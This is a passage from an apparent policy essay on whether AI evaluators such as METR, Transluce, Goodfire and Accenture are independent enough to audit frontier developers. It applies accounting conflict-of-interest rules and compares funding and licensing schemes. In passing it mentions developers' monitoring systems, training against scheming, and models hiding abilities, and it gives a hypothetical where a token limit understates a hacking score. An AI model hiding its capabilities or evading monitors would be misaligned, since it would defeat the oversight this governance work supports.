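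There is also some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. One case can't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a major release.

### Staff who move, and staff who are thinking about it

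People move both ways between evaluators and developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) documents three cases that would concern an auditor.

In one case, a METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment METR published on 5 November. METR disclosed this itself, and Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures, but it is still the clearest conflict of the three. Developers can pay far more than a nonprofit, and elizabethbarnes describes METR as competing directly with them for staff. Accounting firms require people to report such talks and usually take them off the audit. Removing the evaluator would have been hard for METR's small team, but an attestation would have required it. Once the firm has removed the person and someone else has reviewed her work, this tie doesn't bar the organisation from acting as auditor.

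A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other companies. He had apparently left OpenAI by September 2025, and the report covered February and March 2026. The SEC and IESBA rules focus on whether someone worked for the client during the period under examination, so they wouldn't have kept him off the team. His recent employment could still create a familiarity threat, especially if he had to judge former colleagues or work he had started. Bak-Coleman objects that METR didn't list this employment in the report's independence checklist, and notes that *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

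The third person had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. The threat depends on how much the two jobs overlapped. Persuasion and mental health are related, but advising on one doesn't mean he was judging his own work when he evaluated the other. An accounting firm would probably disclose the consulting to its client and have someone else review his part of the report.

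Developers are starting to address these moves. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. An auditor would also need her own rules, because a client shouldn't be the only one to decide whether its auditor has a conflict.

### Shared offices, friends and spouses

METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered conflicted, and that the same history among her firm's managers would also matter.

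He is right that the rules restrict personal ties, but he makes them sound stricter than they are. IESBA bans people from an audit outright if their spouse, partner or dependant holds an important position at the client. For other close relationships, including friendships, the auditor has to judge how serious the threat to independence is and respond to it. A friendship between a METR researcher and an Anthropic engineer could keep that researcher off an audit without disqualifying METR. If METR's leaders had such ties to the Anthropic managers responsible for compliance, taking one researcher off the audit wouldn't be enough.

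The auditors' rules don't specifically prohibit sharing a building, and many auditors spend months at a client's office. But they usually return to their own firm, where most colleagues have nothing to do with the client. Six of METR's roughly 35 employees now have workspace at Anthropic, and METR's regular office also hosts people from AI labs. A separate office would be a fairly cheap safeguard for an audit team.

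A tie through marriage is easier to judge. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to an AI safety official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told her that the official joined the board after the investigation ended.

An audit rule that bars the spouse of a serving director wouldn't apply to an investigation that finished before the director was appointed. But an auditor would ask when the two sides began discussing the seat, because a prospective appointment can also threaten independence. From now on, the investigator shouldn't work on an audit of OpenAI's safety compliance, particularly since the foundation's board has a committee that oversees safety. METR could still assign the audit to others, provided she didn't supervise them.

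### Investors with a stake in the evaluator

In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman links to the companies' announcements of the investment and the assessment, and notes that these announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

If Anthropic still has its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire can't audit Anthropic. The SEC prohibits a client from investing in its audit firm, and the Illinois Act bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor. Such a stake is one of the few ties that the Act's wording clearly covers.

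The rules are less direct about whether Goodfire could audit OpenAI. They mostly concern an auditor's interests in the client, whereas Anthropic, which owns part of Goodfire, is the client's competitor. Goodfire could be biased in either direction, because Anthropic might prefer to see a rival criticised, while Goodfire might be lenient to win more work from OpenAI. Bak-Coleman describes a policy of two American heart associations that does cover ties to competitors. A panel member with ties to a competing drug maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

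Goodfire's ties to OpenAI are a more serious problem. It is helping to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, so as an auditor it would later be judging systems it had helped to fix. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an auditor could hardly examine a company while discussing a sale to that company.

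In its published criteria for evaluators, Anthropic asks for independence as well as expertise. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition is easy to apply, but the condition on operational dependence is more demanding, and free research access could plausibly breach it.

### Donors with a stake in the developer

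For nonprofit evaluators, donors matter more than owners. Bak-Coleman describes a common pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell had similar links to the groups that checked their pollution.

Gyges traces one such chain to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. He suspects that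 Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits he can't prove it.

The $10 million would be about 14 percent of the $71 million that METR recently raised, if it is part of that sum. An informed outsider would want to know whether the donor could influence METR's future funding and how much the donor's wealth depends on Anthropic. The auditors' rules don't give a clear answer, because accounting firms earn fees and don't usually have donors. With several other large funders, METR could probably manage this tie by disclosing it and limiting the share of its funding that comes from any one source.

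METR has a rule against donations from employees of frontier companies. It was previously open to such gifts within limits, according to elizabethbarnes. The rule doesn't cover people who invest in those companies without working for them.

Transluce has a more direct tie. In 2025, it got 32 percent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and another 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all in unrestricted personal donations. None of the donors may have any say over Transluce's work. But if Transluce audited Anthropic, nearly a third of its income would have come from people whose employer might suffer from a bad report. That would probably fail the general test, even though no specific rule covers it. The 6 percent from OpenAI employees looks manageable, particularly since Transluce publishes both figures and anyone can see whether they rise.

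### What the critics get right, and the case for insiders

Gyges concludes that METR was never meaningfully independent of Anthropic, and that if METR disagrees, it should pay an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argues more broadly that even if every evaluator behaves well, the public may not trust a system in which the same small group of people funds, builds and checks AI. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the evaluation groups too close to the leading companies.

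In reply, AI companies and safety officials told her that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. This explains why the ties exist, but a shortage of qualified people doesn't make an auditor with those ties independent.

A stronger defence is that insiders find things outsiders would miss. elizabethbarnes argues that developers' safety cases increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to keep up with the research. For example, METR's May review of Anthropic gave little weight to the company's staff survey, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. An accountant could have noticed the small sample, but would have been less likely to know about that problem. METR also found weaknesses in both companies'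 monitoring systems, which someone without internal access could not have tested properly.

Developers make a similar case for outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one benefit of such testing. An evaluator can provide that protection even if its ties to the company disqualify it from signing a compliance opinion.

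The evaluators' own proposals deal mainly with commercial ties. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, evaluators that do other significant commercial business with the company, and payment that depends on the findings. It also asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate other potential conflicts. An auditor would accept all of this, but an evaluator that had done joint research with the company for a decade could still pass the letter's minimum bans.

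### Which evaluators could sign, and what their tests are still worth

Auditors have to consider their ties together, so several ties that are each manageable alone can still rule out an audit. The table applies this to particular pairs of organisations. Its answers are judgements based on the ties as of early December 2026, not rulings by any regulator.

| Evaluator and developer | Ties that matter most | Could it sign a compliance opinion on this developer? |
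| --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Anthropic | Free research access; social ties; job talks during a review | Not at present. It would have to pay for or give up the research access and assemble a team without personal ties |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Joint studies of training against scheming | Not on whether that training is adequate; possibly on dates and approvals |
| Transluce and OpenAI | Hopes for a larger assessment; 6 percent of 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees | Possibly, with safeguards and no client veto |
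| Transluce and Anthropic | 32 percent of 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees | Probably not until that share falls a long way |
| Goodfire and Anthropic | Anthropic's investment | No, if Anthropic still has its stake |
| Goodfire and OpenAI | Help with monitoring and debugging training | No, for any period in which it does that work |

Gyges is therefore probably right that METR couldn't audit Anthropic under accountants' rules today, although free research access is a stronger reason than friendship. METR's tests of Anthropic's models can still be useful. When METR reports that a model completed a task, another evaluator can often run the same task on the released model, and readers can examine how METR counted the result. Readers of a compliance opinion can't repeat the auditor's work, because the logs and approvals are confidential, so they have to trust whoever signed the opinion.

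Some evaluations also require that kind of trust. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can recheck the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November reports, so METR's ties to Anthropic matter more in those reports than in a test of a public model. Those ties are a reason to have a second evaluator, with different ties, look at the same evidence.

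## Ways to get both expertise and independence

An evaluator whose ties to a developer bar it from signing a compliance opinion may still know more about that developer's models than any auditor. Several arrangements make use of that knowledge without letting the evaluator judge its own work or a developer that supports it. They differ in who chooses the assessor, who pays and who signs the opinion.

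| Arrangement | Who picks and pays | Who signs | Threat it reduces | Threat it leaves | Cost in expertise or access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure and recusal | The developer picks; the developer, donors or the evaluator pay | The evaluator | Hidden ties; conflicts of individual staff | Ties of the whole organisation | Loses the people with conflicts |
| Split engagement | The developer picks and pays an auditor, who hires specialists | The auditor | The evaluator judging its own work | The client's fee; the specialists' ties | The auditor has to learn enough to question specialists |
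| Assignment by a third party | An administrator picks, and pays with developers' money | The assigned assessor | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Research ties | New assessors need time to learn the company |
| State licensing | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The licensed organisation | Unqualified assessors | Shopping within the list | Fewer assessors to choose from |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer buys cover; the insurer can pick and pay an assessor | The insurer signs a policy, not a compliance opinion | Leniency, because the insurer pays for accidents | Losses above the policy's limit | Insurers have little past data on AI accidents |
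| Government testing | The government | The government body, for test results only | Dependence on fees | Political pressure; dependence on access | Rarely covers compliance |

### Disclosing ties and removing people

The simplest arrangement is to keep the evaluator, disclose its ties to readers, and take anyone with a serious conflict off the work. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for this is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling a third-party AI evaluation independent. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a standard and a checklist. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce itself, which founded and chairs the Forum.

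In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum followed AEF-1 with an open letter on evaluators who work inside companies. The letter sets out terms on payment, access and publication, and cites AEF-1 as an example of how to codify them.

| Subject | Condition | Document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The developer under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | AEF-1 |
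| Conflicts | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts, including a competitor's stake in it and any staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | AEF-1 |
| Payment | No reward depends on the findings, and funding continues even if they are unflattering | September letter |
| Access | Evaluators get the systems, data and tools that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and can talk to employees alone | September letter |
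| Publication | Evaluators publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, restricted to interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | September letter |

The Forum's approach also includes recusal. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says people should stay off an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company.

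These conditions are looser than those for auditors. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, whereas the SEC bars an audit client from making any investment in its audit firm. Recusal also works only for conflicts that affect particular people. Everyone at Fernhill benefits from its free use of Larkfield's models, for example, so nobody there could take over from a recused colleague.

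### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's wording lets serious conflicts of interest through. The checklist question on employment covers staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone can truthfully answer no if they left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it, or are waiting for a job offer from it. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and METR recorded "No" for this question.

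METR disclosed the talks anyway, as AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably required. But a less careful or less honest evaluator could have answered "No" and disclosed nothing more. A better question would be whether anyone on the team has worked for, advised or discussed a job with the developer or a competitor in the past four years.

His second objection is that AEF-1 bars control only by the company under evaluation. Anthropic could therefore control an organisation that evaluates its competitor OpenAI, as long as that organisation disclosed any stake Anthropic held.

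Bak-Coleman illustrates the other gaps with an invented evaluator. The evaluator gives his shares in a developer to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from a charity whose founder has invested in the developer. While he is evaluating the developer, it offers him a job, and he worries that a harsh report would lose him the job and any future evaluations. Bak-Coleman says that none of the checklist's specific prompts would reveal any of these conflicts.

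Better drafting could fix most of this. The Forum could extend its questions to siblings, parents and close friends, and ask evaluators to find out whether their largest donors own stakes in AI companies. Future access is harder to deal with because every evaluator that needs unreleased models hopes to be invited back. A disclosure of that hope would appear in every report, so readers would learn very little from it.

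Contracts can further protect an evaluator's independence. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment. They also recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't cut access when evaluators follow up on a worrying finding. This protects the current review, but the developer could still refuse access for the next one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes written access terms that last several years for joint testing between governments, and similar terms would help a nonprofit evaluator.

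After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. The Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly to his second, which he published on 3 December 2026. In its September letter, the Forum had conceded that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective.

### An auditor who signs and specialists who advise

In a split engagement, an accounting or certification firm signs the compliance opinion and hires an evaluator for the technical questions. The Illinois Act allows this by letting an auditor contract with experts in frontier-model safety. Brundage recommends subcontracting or consortia where no single organisation has all the expertise, and Kalkar and colleagues add that one lead organisation should remain accountable.

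ISAE 3000 puts four duties on an auditor who plans to use a specialist's work:

- She evaluates whether the specialist is competent, capable and objective. For an outside specialist, this includes asking about interests and relationships that could threaten objectivity.
- She learns enough about the specialist's field to do the other steps properly.
- She agrees with the specialist on the nature, scope and objectives of the work.
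- She evaluates whether the finished work is adequate for her purposes.

If her report mentions the specialist, the wording can't imply that she is any less responsible for the conclusion.

Suppose Larkfield's framework bars the release of any model that completes more than 60 percent of the hacking tasks, and Larkfield recorded 52 percent for Heron. The auditor can confirm from the logs that the score was 52. She hires an evaluator to check whether Larkfield measured it properly, and he reports that Heron ran out of tokens on a tenth of the tasks, which Larkfield counted as failures. With a higher limit, Heron could have scored up to 62 percent. Before the auditor puts this in her report, she has to understand why the token limit matters, check his count against the logs, and decide whether the framework required a higher limit. If it didn't specify one, Larkfield may have followed its rule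 and still released a model that was too good at hacking.

The standard doesn't count an outside specialist as part of the audit team, so the specialist doesn't have to meet every independence rule that applies to the auditor. An evaluator who wrote one paper with Larkfield's staff years ago might therefore be acceptable. But hiring Fernhill through an accounting firm wouldn't make it a fair judge of its own hacking test.

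The main danger of a split engagement is that the independent auditor knows too little to disagree with the specialist, who then effectively makes the decision. Anyone commissioning the audit can test for this when interviewing the auditor by giving her a specialist's report with a planted error, such as a score from the wrong version of a model, and asking what she would do with it.

Who hires the specialist also matters. If Larkfield pays an evaluator to test Heron and gives the results to its auditor, those results are part of Larkfield's own evidence. The auditor may use them, but she must consider the evaluator's competence and objectivity and whether the work supports the claims Larkfield bases on it.

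### The AICPA and AIUC offering

Accountants have begun to sell something close to a split engagement. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that combines SOC 2 with certification under AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an established attestation of a service provider's controls over matters such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 certification involves technical testing of AI agents, which is repeated every quarter.

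Quarterly retesting is useful because a developer can change a model the day after an auditor signs. But the offering is built for businesses that sell or use AI agents. A clean SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate wouldn't show whether Larkfield had followed its safety framework, unless someone added the commitments in that framework to the criteria.

The two sides of this market also share people. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer, as Bak-Coleman points out in his first article. Someone who wants a second opinion on METR's work should know about this connection, though it isn't a tie to a developer.

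Desai calls the offering promising but says better methods won't be enough without credible assessors. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. She also wants the process to stay affordable for smaller developers. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, and most of these requirements would be easier for a firm like that to meet than for a research nonprofit. The requirements are still sensible. An independent quality review, for example, could catch an auditor who had let a client narrow the scope until the audit was unlikely to find a problem, a case Desai worries about.

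### Large firms: technical skill and other business

Accenture is the most prominent test of whether a big commercial company can do this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Accenture would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, so much of that capacity presumably doesn't exist yet. Accenture has real expertise in how businesses use AI, but telling whether a model is hiding its abilities is a different skill. The best evidence of that skill would be published evaluations that other researchers can criticise.

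Accenture's other business hinders its independence more than its technical skill does. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly.

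The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Under the letter's terms, an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates, which would seem to exclude Accenture. SEC Rule 2-01 would probably disqualify it as an auditor too, because a joint business group goes well beyond an ordinary purchase. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rule against evaluators that depend on it, since a business group built around Claude could not survive without Anthropic, even though Accenture as a whole could.

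Accenture's model tests can still be useful, especially if others can repeat them. But Anthropic's announcement also says that embedded evaluators can verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". Accenture shouldn't verify this for Anthropic while it is also selling Claude.

A Big Four firm would have the same problem with any developer whose models its consultants help sell. Giving the audit to a different department wouldn't solve it, because the firm as a whole earns money from those sales.

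### Letting someone else choose and pay

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which AI companies neither choose nor directly pay their assessors. The assessors would be "independent verification organizations", licensed bodies that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. The law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund. Assessors would compete for each job by submitting a plan setting out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject plans that weren't technically good enough, then compare the prices of the rest. The company could object to the chosen assessor by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the assessor's qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

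The fund would pay assessors as they completed agreed stages of work, regardless of the result, which would remove a temptation to exaggerate failures. It would also reserve money for repeat tests that neither the company nor the first assessor could block.

The Gujarat experiment, which also took the choice and payment of auditors away from the companies, gives this plan stronger evidence than any other arrangement here has. Kalkar and colleagues draw on other precedents, several of which support only part of their plan:

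- Listed companies in the United States pay compulsory fees to the PCAOB, but the money funds oversight of auditors. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.
- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. This is the closest match, but the regulator can also let the firm make the appointment.
- Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about its content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust protects the money already in it, but the board depends on Meta for more.

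Assigning assessors would lose some expertise, since one that has never seen Larkfield's systems might spend weeks learning where the logs are. The administrator would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad plan. Most of the institutions in the proposal don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote its independent evaluation, so they could benefit from the fund.

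Central payment doesn't remove research ties either. If ten organisations could competently assess Larkfield and seven did joint research with it or used its models for free, a random draw would pick a conflicted assessor 70 percent of the time. The administrator would have to exclude those seven, leaving three that might all be busy. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff.

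Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary version, in which developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund that the Frontier Model Forum helps start. The fund could begin without a new law and would weaken the link between any one company and its assessor. But developers could still stop paying if they collectively disliked the results. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

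A developer doesn't have to wait for these funds. It could ask an outside body to choose its auditor from a list of qualified firms, appoint that auditor for several years, and put the fees in a trust at the start.

### Licensed verifiers, or insurers

Several American legislators want governments to license verification organisations. Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May 2026, set up a pilot with up to five approved organisations, whose verification can help a company defend itself in a civil case. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to have a licensed organisation assess them every six months. A proposed Ohio law would let the attorney general revoke a licence if the holder lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues also list California's voluntary scheme, SB 813, as enacted in September, but AI Frontiers'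 *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says it failed, so anyone relying on it should check the statute.

A licence can exclude assessors that lack skill or have obvious conflicts, and the threat of losing it gives the others a reason to be careful. But a licence to assess doesn't necessarily authorise compliance work. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular AI service in a particular setting, not to the developer in general. An assessor with that kind of licence could verify that Heron was safe enough for a hospital's appointment system without examining whether Larkfield followed its framework.

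An essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under these schemes. Competing for developers' business may make verifiers more lenient, though supporters of licensing expect competition to improve standards. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that disliked one agency's rating of their securities could go to another. A 2026 federal discussion draft would further weaken verifiers' incentive to be strict by protecting them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

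The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money when something goes wrong, so it has a good reason to hire a demanding assessor and charge careless companies more. Assessors would still want repeat business, but their client would be an insurer that needs accurate answers.

This works best for accidents that are fairly common and affordable. Suppose Larkfield has to carry $1 billion of cover, and an attack using Heron causes $50 billion of damage. The insurer pays 2 percent of the loss, so it has far less reason to prevent such an attack than the public does. An insurer could also collect premiums for years before a rare catastrophe revealed that its assessors had been too lenient. Brundage notes that some insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, which suggests they are not confident they can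 price those risks.

Insurers also care about losses rather than whether a developer kept its promises. If Larkfield tested Heron two days late and nothing went wrong, its insurer might not mind, but an Illinois auditor would have to report the delay. Insurance could therefore push developers to be safer, but it would not replace a compliance attestation.

### Government testers

Taxpayers fund government testers, so they don't lose a client if they write a harsh report. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests mainly for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on people and society, and models' ability to act autonomously. It doesn't list compliance with developers' frameworks as a priority. An auditor could still use its results, for example to compare Larkfield's hacking score with one from a tester that Larkfield doesn't pay.

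Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network publishes guidance for third-party evaluators, most recently NAAIMES (2026). This guidance could give auditors a common standard for judging a specialist's methods.

Being part of a government doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* looks at who controls the test design, computing power, money and model access. In one of the network's joint exercises on AI agents, Kenya got access through the exercise itself, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A tester in that position can take part in an evaluation but may be unable to repeat or continue it alone. Governments can also have reasons to go easy on a developer,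 such as buying its models or wanting it to open offices in their country.

### Choosing for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's board chooses an auditor in November 2027, before the year that the audit will cover. Three organisations apply:

- Fernhill still has its joint research and free access, as well as its part in designing the hacking test.
- Dunmore, an accounting firm, has a joint sales agreement with Larkfield under which its consultants install Larkfield's models for hospitals and banks.
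- Askerton, a certification firm, does no other business with Larkfield. One of its engineers left Larkfield in June 2027 and still owns shares in the company.

The board asks all three for the same information: income and free services from Larkfield and its competitors over the past four years, any advice they have given Larkfield, shares held by the proposed team and their close relatives, and any discussions about jobs. It also asks who owns or funds each organisation and whether those owners or funders have stakes in AI companies. Then it checks each applicant's particular ties.

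| Applicant | Check | Could it sign the 2028 compliance opinion? | What else could it do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernhill | Work out what its free access would cost at normal prices | No | Test Heron and explain the hacking test to the auditor |
| Dunmore | Read the sales agreement and find out how much each side earns from it | Only if it ends the agreement before 1 January 2028 and any remaining threat is acceptable | Help Larkfield's managers prepare their own compliance statement, if it isn't the auditor |
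| Askerton | Find out who on the team can judge technical evidence | Yes, with the engineer off the audit | Hire specialists where it lacks skill |

Larkfield gives Fernhill free access worth $1.5 million a year, equal to a quarter of Fernhill's $6 million budget. Even if Larkfield started charging for it, Fernhill would still have designed the test and would still regularly co-author papers with the people it had to examine.

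Dunmore knows how to run an attestation, and ending the sales agreement would remove its most obvious conflict. The board should ask whether Dunmore hopes to revive the agreement later, because an auditor who expects to do business with a client again has a reason to stay friendly. If Dunmore won't rule that out for as long as it serves as auditor, the board shouldn't appoint it.

Askerton has the fewest ties and the least technical experience. Its engineer's shares are a clear conflict, so he can't work on the audit or influence it. The rest of the team can check dates, approvals and digital fingerprints without him. But nobody at Askerton has designed a hacking test, which becomes a problem if Larkfield adopts a rule barring the release of any model that scores above 60 percent on one.

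For that rule, Askerton needs an evaluator that had no part in designing the test. Fernhill can provide the test records and explain how the scoring works, but Askerton should treat Fernhill's opinion of the test as evidence from Larkfield's side. If Askerton can't find another specialist, it can still give an opinion on dates and approvals in a voluntary audit, if its report makes clear that the opinion doesn't cover the score. The Illinois Act doesn't let Larkfield leave out part of its framework, so in an audit under that law Askerton might have to qualify its opinion or disclaim one.

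The board hires Askerton to sign the attestation and Fernhill to test Heron. An independent committee of directors, rather than the safety team that works with Fernhill, should negotiate both contracts. Askerton's contract should fix its fees for three years and require Larkfield to announce any early dismissal and the reason for it. Fernhill's contract should guarantee its research access until the end of 2029, even if Fernhill reports that Heron can break into every network it tries.
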